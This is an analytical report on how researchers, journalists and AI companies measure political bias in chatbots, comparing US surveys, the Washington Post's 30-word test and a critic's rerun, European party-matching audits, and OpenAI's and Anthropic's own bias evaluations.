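Respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and one widely used model as left-leaning on 24. They perceived the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI, while the average slants of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Respondents saw no slant in Google's Gemini on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*. Harrison's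 article also reports that OpenAI's slant was four times Google's, but the ratio means little because Google's slant could be zero.

Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, so a different mix of respondents would have produced different averages. If, for example, Republicans rate an answer 0.4 points left of neutral and Democrats rate it 0.1 points left, the average is 0.25 points left in an evenly split sample and 0.31 in one that is 70% Republican. The direction would change only if the two parties disagreed about it, and they mostly agreed. Democrats saw a leftward slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, and Republicans saw one in all eight. If the result came only from Republicans' suspicion of technology companies, Democrats should have found the same answers neutral or right-leaning.

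### What readers can and cannot notice

Perceived slant is a good measure of how an answer strikes American readers, which matters to a company that wants both parties to trust its product, but it is a weaker measure of fairness. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, called for abolishing the death penalty because "human life is always valuable". It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. Most Americans have heard those arguments and can notice that they are missing. On a less familiar subject, a reader may not know what the model left out, so a lopsided answer could pass as balanced.

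Readers can also mistake hedging for fairness. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed the models to be neutral, respondents, especially Republicans, perceived less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". Hedging is an improvement on the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, but it would be a poor response to a question with a clear answer. Hall gives the example of a user who asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm. Gemini replied that it was for each person to decide.

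The researchers tried to limit this problem by choosing value questions that facts alone can't settle. They also pointed out that members of both parties saw slant on many topics, which would be odd if Republicans were simply objecting to accurate information. Both arguments are reasonable, though some of the questions later proved hard to defend as conflicts between two mainstream values.

The ranking changed within months. In a second run, on models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok came out furthest left. Every major model except Gemini was still noticeably left of neutral in the combined ratings, although Democratic raters saw a leftward slant in only three of the five models Hall lists. The companies had released new models in the meantime, so the change in ranking may reflect those releases rather than an unreliable method. Even so, a ranking of companies goes out of date quickly,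 and surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat often.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer models on "political questions designed by researchers", as its reporter Kevin Schaul put it (quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*). The questions match the 2025 survey's in number and subject. This time a reporter, not the public, judged whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both.

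The Post also gave the models a system prompt that limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The models were also not to mention the prompt's details, write in the first person, or give "the essay" a title. Short answers are quick to score and easy to print, but 30 words leaves room for perhaps two short sentences.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 30. The last column shows how Americans had seen each company's models in the first survey of 2025:

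| Model | Left-only answers, June 2026 | Company's perceived slant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 24 (80%) | Furthest left |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 (70%) | Indistinguishable from neutral |
| Gab Arya | 15 (50%) | No figure |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 (43%) | Left-leaning |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 12 (40%) | Second furthest left |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (7%) | Indistinguishable from neutral |

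OpenAI and Google are at opposite ends in both audits, which suggests that the difference between them doesn't depend on one set of judges or one generation of models. DeepSeek moved from neutral to second furthest left, but its model, the judges and possibly the instructions had changed, so the table can't show which change was responsible. It is surprising that Arya is so far up the list, since the right-wing platform Gab says it built the model with "Christian values and conservative principles".

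The Post's labels seem reliable. A critic who later reran the test had an AI grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, label all 180 of the Post's answers, and its labels matched the Post's on 178. With the Post's prompt, the critic's rerun produced similar results for GPT-5.5 and a left-only share of 38.0% for Claude, compared with 43.3% in the Post's test. The rerun's percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model in each condition, or five per question, so an unlucky single draw can't explain the Post's results for these two models.

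### Brevity and direction

The 30-word limit makes it harder to present both sides of a political dispute, but Gemini did so in 28 of its 30 answers. The Post did measure a real difference in how models answer when given very little space.

Brevity also can't explain which side the models left out. A model with no lean that had room for only one argument should give the right-wing one about as often as the left-wing one. GPT-5.5 gave 25 one-sided answers, and 24 of them were left-wing. If each had been a coin toss, 24 or more would be left-wing less than once in a million tries.

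This calculation assumes that both sides of every question were equally defensible, and for some questions they weren't. One asked whether the United States should use its military "to conquer new territories for resources". Of the six models, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy, and this counted as balance. Few Republicans want wars of conquest, so an answer that only opposes them is little evidence of a preference for Democrats. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

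A three-way label also can't distinguish a model that always gives both sides from one that alternates between left-only and right-only answers. Neither has a net lean, but the second would give many users a one-sided answer. Readers need both the left-only and right-only shares to tell them apart. Grok gave more right-wing answers than any other model in the test, including a right-only one on transgender rights, and its 40% left-only share doesn't show that.

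OpenAI has made a different objection to tests of this kind. After another group tested one of its models in October 2026, the company said that testing a model through its developer interface doesn't show what people see in ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). This has some force because ChatGPT adds its own instructions and may draw on what it remembers about a user. But the objection is incomplete without evidence that ChatGPT's answers differ in political lean. OpenAI had already published its own test of political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which opens by saying ChatGPT shouldn't be biased in any direction.

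### From 80% to 15.8%

The critic who reran the Post's test thought that it greatly exaggerated the lean. The rerun covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with AI graders in place of the reporter, and the critic published the code and data. It first removed the word limit, then the rest of the system prompt, and finally the questions that the critic considered fringe. These are the shares of left-only answers:

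| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's prompt | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

With the last set of choices, GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1% of its answers, almost exactly the reverse of the Post's headline figure for it, and Claude presented both sides in all of its answers. Whether this is a correction depends on what each change did.

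Removing the 30-word limit changed the task. An auditor who wants to know what a person reads after typing a political question into a chatbot should remove it, because almost nobody asks for an answer that short. For that purpose, the limit produced an artifact of 18 percentage points in GPT-5.5 and 21 in Claude. But people do read short AI answers elsewhere. According to a Pew survey that the Algorithms+Elections Project cites, 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results. Someone designing a product with very short answers would want to know which argument the model keeps when space is limited, and the Post's version comes closer to measuring that.

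Without the 30-word limit, Claude's left-only share fell by more than half, while GPT-5.5's fell by less than a quarter, so an auditor can't correct other models' 30-word results by subtracting a standard amount.

**The rest of the system prompt** had the largest effect on GPT-5.5, lowering its left-only share by another 28 points. Removing the sentences one at a time suggested that the instruction not to give the essay a title was responsible, probably because it contains the word "essay" and school essays usually argue for one side. Paraphrases without that word seemed to confirm this, although the differences between individual sentences were within the margin of error. The critic had expected the reading level to be responsible, since simple language leaves less room for qualifications.

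If this explanation is right, this is the clearest artifact of the three. Röttger and colleagues asked for opinion pieces on purpose. The Post's instruction was only meant to stop the models from adding titles, but a single word in it may have accidentally prompted persuasive writing.

Removing the whole prompt also removed the reading level and the ban on the first person, which are legitimate in some tests. A model with no system prompt isn't ChatGPT either, so OpenAI's objection to developer-interface tests applies to the critic's version as well as the Post's.

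The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions where one answer was a fringe position, such as that Russia is an ally, that the government should ban labour unions, or that America needs authoritarianism. Calling a model left-wing because it opposes authoritarianism is a labelling error, and removing such questions corrects it.

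The rule removed far more than a few odd questions, however. The final percentages fit 95 answers, or 19 questions with five answers each, so 11 of the 30 had gone. The models didn't write any new answers at this stage, since the critic took the 95 from the 150 already collected without a system prompt. It is therefore possible to work out what the rule excluded:

| GPT-5.5 without a system prompt | Answers | Left-only | Share |
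|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 questions | 150 | 51 | 34.0% |
| 19 questions kept | 95 | 15 | 15.8% |
| 11 questions dropped | 55 | 36 | 65.5% |

GPT-5.5 was about four times as likely to give a left-only answer on the dropped questions as on the others. Claude gave 14 left-only answers out of 150, all on dropped questions. One would expect this pattern if the right-leaning side of those questions was indefensible, so it supports the critic's diagnosis. It also means that the last step changed the research question from how models answer the whole set to how they answer the part where each party has real support for its assigned side.

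The second question is better for measuring partisan lean. But the 30% threshold is arbitrary, and a position that 29% of Republicans hold still has millions of supporters, who may want to know how a chatbot treats it. An auditor could keep all 30 questions and either report the two groups separately or relabel the sides according to what members of each party believe, which would preserve more information than dropping a third of them.

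The fringe questions alone also can't explain the Post's result. Even if all 11 were among the 24 questions on which GPT-5.5 gave the Post a left-only answer, the remaining 19 would include 13 left-only answers (68%) and only one right-only answer. A split that lopsided towards the left would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. With the Post's prompt, the mainstream questions would therefore still have shown a clear leftward tendency, so the low figure of 15.8% depends heavily on the change of prompt.

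### Presenting both sides and choosing one

A model could describe the best arguments of both parties in every answer and then always recommend the left-wing policy. The Post's method would score that model as perfectly balanced, and so would the rerun as described so far, though few people would call it neutral.

The critic accepted that the three-way label was too coarse and had the AI graders score the answers again under two stricter rules. The first asked whether an answer expressed any preference for the left-wing arguments or failed to give the right-wing ones substantive consideration. The second asked where the answer ended up overall, taking into account the evidence, its weighting, the framing, the concessions and any recommendation. These are the results for the same 95 answers per model:

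| What counts | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing arguments only | 15.8% | 0% |
| Right-wing arguments missing or only token | 21.1% | 0% |
| Any leftward preference | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Overall position left of centre | 67.4% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5's lean now looks nearly as common as in the Post's test, although the answers and questions are the same ones that produced the 15.8% figure. Assuming that the 15 left-only answers are among the 69 that showed a leftward preference, the other 54 must come from the 77 answers that presented both sides. About 70% of GPT-5.5's apparently balanced answers therefore still favoured the left, and the objection applies to its answers on most of these questions.

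The preference was usually mild. The graders placed only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers solidly on the left, and most of its other left-of-centre answers were moderate. An answer that presents both cases fairly and finds one slightly stronger is very different from an answer that hides one of them. The 80% figure measures missing arguments and the 72.6% figure measures any tilt, so their closeness is a coincidence.

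The critic introduced the second rule because some questions were loaded. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", which makes the conservative side sound opposed to academic freedom. A fair-minded answer might defend academic freedom and so count as left-leaning. Judging the overall position lowered GPT-5.5's figure by only about five points but nearly halved Claude's. Loaded wording may therefore explain a good part of Claude's small lean but little of GPT-5.5's. Rewriting the questions would be a more direct test, since an answer to a loaded question doesn't show how the model would have answered a fair one.

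Forcing a choice is another way to reveal a hidden preference. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, did this before the November 2026 midterms, in the test that OpenAI objected to. It asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, telling them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

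These leans are very large, but ordinary users would seldom see them in this form. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's study of real ChatGPT accounts, outright recommendations almost never appeared. The gap between the two studies shows why forced-choice answers are a poor estimate of what a chatbot volunteers, even when they expose a strong tendency. The size of the gap isn't a precise measure, because the studies used different questions and accessed the model differently.

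Convovo's result for Grok is another reason not to treat lean as one quantity. Grok 4.3 gave mainly left-leaning arguments in the Post's policy test whenever it took one side, and an earlier Grok came out furthest left in Hall's second survey. But Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly chose Republicans in Convovo's test. xAI may have changed the model between versions, but the tasks also differ. Grok searched the web in Convovo's test, and its search results included the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. A model that argues for left-wing policies based on its training can still favour right-wing candidates when it relies on search results.

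### Holding the rerun to the same standard

The critic chose the 30% rule and the stricter scoring after reading the Post's results, and was arguing that the report contributed to a false story about AI companies promoting radical leftism. This is the forking-paths problem that Gelman and Loken describe. Each change had a sensible justification, and the first three all lowered the left-only share. If the Post had reported that chatbots were balanced, the critic might never have looked for fringe questions, and another critic might have looked for questions that made the models seem too neutral.

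This concern is smaller for the rerun because the critic reported every stage, not only the last one, and anyone can check the published data. The critic also published the 72.6%, which weakens the case against the Post, while someone looking for a low number would have stopped at 15.8%.

The word limit, the rest of the system prompt and the fringe questions can each be included or left out, which makes eight combinations. Reporting the changes in a single sequence covers only four of them, and the apparent contribution of each change depends on the order. Dropping the fringe questions lowered GPT-5.5's left-only share by 18 points when this was the last change, but with the Post's prompt it could have lowered the newspaper's 80% by at most 12 points.

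The AI graders add another uncertainty. Hall says that models' ratings of political slant often diverge from those of real Americans, and that companies' own models are poorly suited to detecting biases they may share. The critic used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to grade answers from the same two companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with every label Claude Fable 5 had given the 95 answers to mainstream questions, but two graders with the same lean can agree and both be wrong. If both label moderately left-wing positions as centrist, even 72.6% could be too low.

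The critic's checks are more convincing for the simple labels than for the stricter ones. The agreement with the Post on 178 of 180 labels is for answers of 30 words or fewer, where it is easy to see whether a second side appears. Without the word limit, Claude Fable 5 sometimes labelled answers "both" because they mentioned right-wing ideas, even when they gave those ideas little credence. A third model agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 90.2% of the disputed cases, and the critic read 20 of them and agreed with it in 19. Like the objection about presenting both sides, these disputes are about how much credence a side must get to count, and the grader's view of that can decide the result.

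A panel of Democrats and Republicans could judge the 95 longer answers as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents judged theirs. If both groups saw most of GPT-5.5's answers as left-leaning, the 72.6% would reflect a tilt that readers notice. If they saw most as neutral, the graders would be detecting a tilt too slight for readers to notice, though it might still influence them.

In the rerun, GPT-5.5 scored further left than Claude Opus 4.8 with every prompt, with and without the fringe questions, and under every scoring rule. The gap ranged from about 16 to 52 percentage points. But both models' scores come from a single question set, and the critic had seen those scores before choosing the rules. Applying the same 30% threshold and stricter scoring to new questions would be a fairer test of whether the order holds.

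## European election audits and the choice of questions

Dropping the fringe questions more than halved GPT-5.5's left-only share in the rerun of the Washington Post's test. European auditors also have to choose which questions to include, as well as what to compare the answers with. Most European parliaments contain many parties, so an auditor can report which party a model's answers are closest to. Four recent audits did this, and their conclusions range from "middle-ground" to consistently left-leaning.

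### Four audits

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write about 107 political issues shortly before Sweden's election of September 2026. They took 97 of the issues from three voting advice applications, whose makers had recorded where each of the eight parties in parliament stood, and added ten of their own. They combined every issue with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, each in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, which made 148,302 prompts across the six models. An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals. The researchers had not finished checking the grader's labels against human ones when they released the paper.

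In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used real motions instead of a questionnaire: 2,701 from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They showed each model only the part of a motion that proposes an action and told it to answer "for" or "against". On the Spanish motions, it could also abstain.

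In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues asked models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to take positions on statements from candidate tests, which are questionnaires that match voters to candidates. The University of Copenhagen describes the results in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025) gave GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and Grok 3 mini the 38 statements from the 2025 federal election edition of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application. They asked about each statement 100 times.

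| Audit | Who wrote the items | Form of answer | Reference parties | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Mostly the makers of three voting advice applications | Written texts, graded by an AI | 8 | Average distance per issue |
| Netherlands, Norway, Spain | Politicians | "For" or "against" | 15, 9 and 10 | Share of identical votes; position on a map of the parties |
| Denmark | Makers of candidate tests | Position on each statement | Danish parties | Position on a map with an economic and a social axis |
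| Germany | Federal Agency for Civic Education | Agree, neutral or disagree | 6 | Share of identical answers |

In Sweden, the Social Democrats were the nearest party for all six models. In the three parliaments, the models voted most often with left-wing, green and social democratic parties and least often with the far right. The Danish researchers placed their models at or to the left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and a green party, The Alternative. In Germany, the best match was always the Greens or the Social Democrats (tied once with the socialist party Die Linke), and the worst was always the right-wing AfD.

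### How the questions can choose the party

Suppose that a model has answered 14 questions, and that an auditor compares its answers with those of two parties:

| Subject | Questions | Same answer as party A | Same answer as party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Schools, energy and defence | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Crime | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A test made up of the first two groups has ten questions, and the model agrees with A on seven of them and with B on four. A test made up of the last two groups also has ten questions, but the model agrees with A on four and with B on seven. The two tests share six questions, and the model's answers do not change between them. Across all 14 questions, the model agrees with A on eight and with B on eight.

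Faulborn and colleagues provide the best empirical evidence of this effect. They gave every model both the 62 PCT propositions and 27 items from the World Values Survey, with the same prompts and classifier, so any systematic difference between a model's two scores should come from the items.

They first worked out each model's rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. Then they combined the two:

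lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The lean score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with every proposition has a net agreement of 1 on both sides, so its score is zero. The formula removes the effect of the PCT's uneven split between left-wing and right-wing propositions, so any remaining gap between the questionnaires must come from their subjects or wording.

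Neither questionnaire put any model clearly on the right, and both put GPT-4 near the centre. But the PCT gave GPT-3.5 a stronger left lean than the survey items did, and gave one version of Llama 2 and both versions of Mistral 7B a stronger cultural lean. Faulborn and colleagues say that the PCT "exaggerates" the lean of these models, which assumes that the survey items are closer to the truth. They have a good case, because little is known about how the PCT was developed, but the comparison by itself only shows that the questionnaires give different results.

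The order of the models also changed between the two questionnaires. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.71 for economic lean and 0.60 for cultural lean. Ignoring ties, this means that about 8 of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven models switched order on economics, and about 11 on culture.

The wording of a statement can change which way a model appears to lean. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass Test statement that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support", and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing. Many people would accept both statements, so an auditor who used only one would misrepresent a fairly ordinary view of welfare.

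### What a representative set would represent

A sample of questions can only be representative of some larger collection, and auditors rarely say which. It might be everything a parliament votes on, the main disputes of a campaign, or the political questions that people ask chatbots. Each would produce a different test. Voting advice applications, for example, have to include statements on which the parties disagree, since statements on which they agree wouldn't help anyone choose.

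Chen and colleagues object that the makers of such tools select the statements by hand, and instead used every motion from a fixed period. This prevents the auditor from choosing convenient questions and also reduces sampling error. If a model agrees with a party 60% of the time, and the questions are a random sample, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 38 statements but only 1 point with 2,480 motions. Sampling error matters for results like GPT-3.5's in German, where the model matched the Greens on 84% of statements and the Social Democrats on 76%, a difference of three statements.

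A complete record of motions reflects the parliament's agenda, which politicians set. A party that tables many motions on its favourite subject adds many questions to the test. An auditor who wanted to represent voters' concerns would have to weight the motions by subject or sample the same number from each subject.

The Swedish list has a milder version of this problem. It has 13 issues on migration and 8 on education, and each issue counts equally. Three of the migration issues are about language or civic knowledge requirements for citizenship, so a model's position on those requirements counts roughly three times. Reporting the results by subject would let readers apply their own weights. One of the 107 entries, "How does AI affect society?", isn't a proposal.

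### Why a neutral text still has a nearest party

Chalmers University of Technology announced the Swedish results in a press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The evidence for "middle-ground" is weaker than the headline suggests, partly because of how the researchers measured distance.

They scored each text from +2 ("only pro") to −2 ("only con") and averaged the scores for the neutral prompts to get a model's position on an issue, *b*. A party's position, *p*, is −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no neutral option. The distance is |*b* − *p*|, averaged over the 97 issues with known party positions. Unless the model takes the party's side more strongly than the party does, this equals

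|*p*| − *b* × (sign of *p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model. If a model wrote a balanced text every time, *b* would always be zero, and the model's distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. Its nearest party would be whichever chose "completely agree" and "completely disagree" least often, even if that party was at one end of the political spectrum. GPT comes close to this, because most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 issues. Its distances range only from 1.52, for the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, to 1.78, for the Left Party.

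The second term has a different problem. The "neutral" prompts seem to favour the proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is practically a request for arguments in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue, including leaving the EU and leaving NATO. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, proposals from opposite political sides. A model that supports whatever it is asked to write about will tend to look closer to the parties that agree with more of the statements.

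The statistical tests don't establish that the models are in the middle either. After a correction for the 28 possible pairs of parties, no model's distances to any two parties differed significantly, so the tests couldn't identify which party any model was nearest to.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all six received the same prompts. Grok's positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest, which supports the claim that Grok stands apart. But GPT was the outlier by the average size of the differences, at 0.43, compared with 0.35 for Grok and about 0.25 for the others.

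Grok differed from the other models in its politics, whereas GPT differed mainly by being neutral. For instance, Grok scored +1.55 on allowing the deportation of dual citizens, while the other models averaged +0.68. Some of that gap could come from Grok writing one-sidedly supportive texts more often than any other model, but that can't explain its negative score (−0.46) on a third legal gender. DeepSeek had the second-highest number of issues with mostly one-sided support, yet it was no closer than most other models to the nationalist Sweden Democrats (a distance of 1.75, compared with 1.57 for Grok).

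### One set of votes, two political positions

Chen and colleagues measured how close models were to parties in two ways, and the results differ in the Netherlands. They first counted how often a model and a party voted alike. The models agreed most often with left-progressive parties, including the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals and the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour.

For the second measure, they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties from 0 to 10 on economics (left to right) and on culture (progressive to traditional). They fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. The method works well for parties. When the researchers left out one party at a time, the votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

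On this map, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture, around the midpoint of both scales. The Dutch progressive parties scored about 1 to 2 on culture. Chen and colleagues describe the models as culturally progressive across all three countries, but that description doesn't fit their Dutch map. An auditor could report the same Dutch votes as left-wing or as centrist.

Inconsistent voting might explain the difference. A model that sides with the left on somewhat more than half of the motions and votes erratically on the rest can agree with the left more than with anyone else without having a strongly left-wing record. A tendency to vote "for" could also distort the agreement rates, because a model that supported every motion would agree most with whichever party supported the most motions. Each party's share of "for" votes would therefore be a useful baseline. Rewording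 the instruction had less effect. It changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern in the Dutch and Norwegian tests.

*Hidden Distances* (2026) analyses Danish candidates' answers to a questionnaire for the 2026 election and finds that the two most informative dimensions capture 53.4% of the variation. A map with two axes, like the Danish one, therefore leaves out nearly half of how the candidates differ, so the nearest party on the map may not be the one with the most similar answers.

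In the German audit, the treatment of neutral answers matters most. Kurtulus and Kruspe counted only exact matches, so a neutral answer counted as a mismatch with every party that took a side. When they switched from English to German, GPT-3.5's agreement rose with all six parties, from 58% to 84% for the Greens and from 11% to 26% for the AfD. GPT-3.5 probably took sides more often in German, since a shift to the left or right would hardly raise its agreement with every party. Kurtulus and Kruspe say that other scoring rules would change the agreement rates but not the order of the parties.

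### Where the centre is

Calling a model centrist requires a definition of the centre. For example, five parties might sit at 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and win 5%, 10%, 45%, 25% and 15% of the vote. The midpoint of the scale is 5. The parties' average position is 4.8, or 5.15 when weighted by vote share, and the median voter supports the party at 4. A model at 4.5 is left of centre by the first three definitions and right of centre by the last.

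The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar US test, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest the models look more moderate in Sweden because Swedish politics is further left. Kurtulus and Kruspe argue similarly that in Germany the models' answers resemble the outlook of social groups that make up about 28% to 40% of the population, but they infer this from general descriptions of the groups, not from the groups' answers to the 38 statements.

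The list of reference parties also matters, because removing the nearest party makes another one nearest. The German audit compared the models with six parties and left out the BSW, which combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on migration. A model with those views would have been placed closest to a party whose views it only partly shared. In the Netherlands, GreenLeft and Labour merged during the study period. Chen and colleagues treated them as one party throughout and recorded a zero where the two had voted differently, although the models could answer only "for" or "against".

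### A model's answers and its advice

The party a chatbot recommends to a voter can differ from the party closest to the chatbot's own answers. The Danish researchers also built fictitious voters from candidates' answers and asked models which party each voter should choose. According to the University of Copenhagen, the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Neither of the two parties closest to the models' own answers was among them.

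The German results differ more sharply. Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents. Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke. In the Wahl-O-Mat test, the AfD was always the worst match, and Die Linke was among the better ones. Both results can be right, since a model's own answers might conflict with the AfD's positions while its advice still puts too much weight on a respondent's views about migration.

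Uneven recommendations can also come from plain mistakes. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, wrote five voter profiles, each matching one party in Hungary's 2026 election. ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to name the right party.

Naming the parties can change the result again. When Chen and colleagues told the models which party had proposed a motion, support fell most consistently for motions attributed to right-wing and far-right parties, even though the text was unchanged. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) reports how strongly chatbots recommended parties by name before the 2024 European election. In Denmark, the centre-right Venstre ranked second. Two years later, some of the models in the Danish advice test never ranked Venstre first. The later test matched parties to individual voters and used newer models, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots became less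 favourable to Venstre.

Outside such tests, a chatbot might not name a party at all. Catalan News reported that chatbots mostly avoided recommending one before Spain's general election (*AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election*, 2026).

### Which differences come from the questions

Of these comparisons, only the one by Faulborn and colleagues isolates the effect of the questions, though it changed both their subjects and their wording. The two Dutch results differ only in how the researchers scored the votes. The two Danish results come from different tasks within one project.

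The contrast between Sweden and the three parliaments can't be traced to a single cause because the audits differed in several ways. Bruinsma and colleagues tested large commercial models in use in 2026, while Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and mostly small open models. No model was tested in both audits. One group graded essays and the other forced a vote, and they also used different questions, parties and measures of closeness. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the task, an auditor could give the same models both the Swedish statements and a sample of motions from the Swedish parliament, and ask for a vote and an essay on each. If the models' answers were further left on the motions in both formats, the questions would be the likely reason for the contrast.

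Grok's results have the same problem. Grok 3 mini matched the AfD on only 11% of the Wahl-O-Mat statements in 2025. A year later, Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, asked five chatbots which party would govern Germany most successfully. SuperGrok, another of xAI's chatbots, chose the AfD on nearly half of the economic and social indicators, while the other four gave very different assessments. xAI may have moved its models to the right in the meantime, as the Swedish results also suggest. But Grok 3 mini gave opinions on 38 statements, while SuperGrok made a forecast, which it based mostly on the AfD's own material.

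## Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US purchasing rule

Companies that make language models also test them for political bias. Unlike outside auditors, they can examine real conversations and retrain a model that does badly. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test in the autumn of 2025. By then the US government had announced that it would buy only politically neutral models, so the results could affect sales.

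### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI objected that multiple-choice tests such as the PCT cover only a small part of how people use chatbots. Its own test has about 500 open-ended questions on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the user in the charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", while the user in the charged conservative version complains that "our country is being invaded".

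An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, checked each answer for five faults:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one perspective when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one.
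- Political refusals: declining to engage without a valid reason.

The grader then gave the answer an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation.

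These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The scores also don't show which way a model leans. A model that flatters liberals and conservatives equally would get a high bias score despite having no net lean, and a model that adds a left-wing opinion to every answer could get the same score. The test therefore can't confirm or contradict an audit that places a model left of centre.

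OpenAI does report one result about direction, that charged liberal questions pulled the models furthest from objectivity. This is evidence of a political asymmetry only if the charged questions on both sides are equally provocative. The published examples on family values aren't well matched. The liberal question accuses conservatives by name of using those values to strip women of their rights, while the conservative question is about young women "brainwashed" against having children and never mentions liberals. A model could treat the two differently for reasons unrelated to party.

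To estimate how common bias is in practice, OpenAI applied the same grading method to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and concluded that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. "All responses" includes recipes and computer code, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. An overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of political responses were biased if politics made up 1% of the traffic, or 10% if it made up only 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't give the political share, or the score above which it counted a response as biased, so the estimate is of little use for judging how often people see bias when they ask about politics.

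### Anthropic's paired prompts

Five weeks later, Anthropic released an automated version of a test it had been using since February 2025. The method, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican health care policy, and compares the answers. Anthropic combined 150 US political topics with nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and analytical questions, to make 1,350 pairs.

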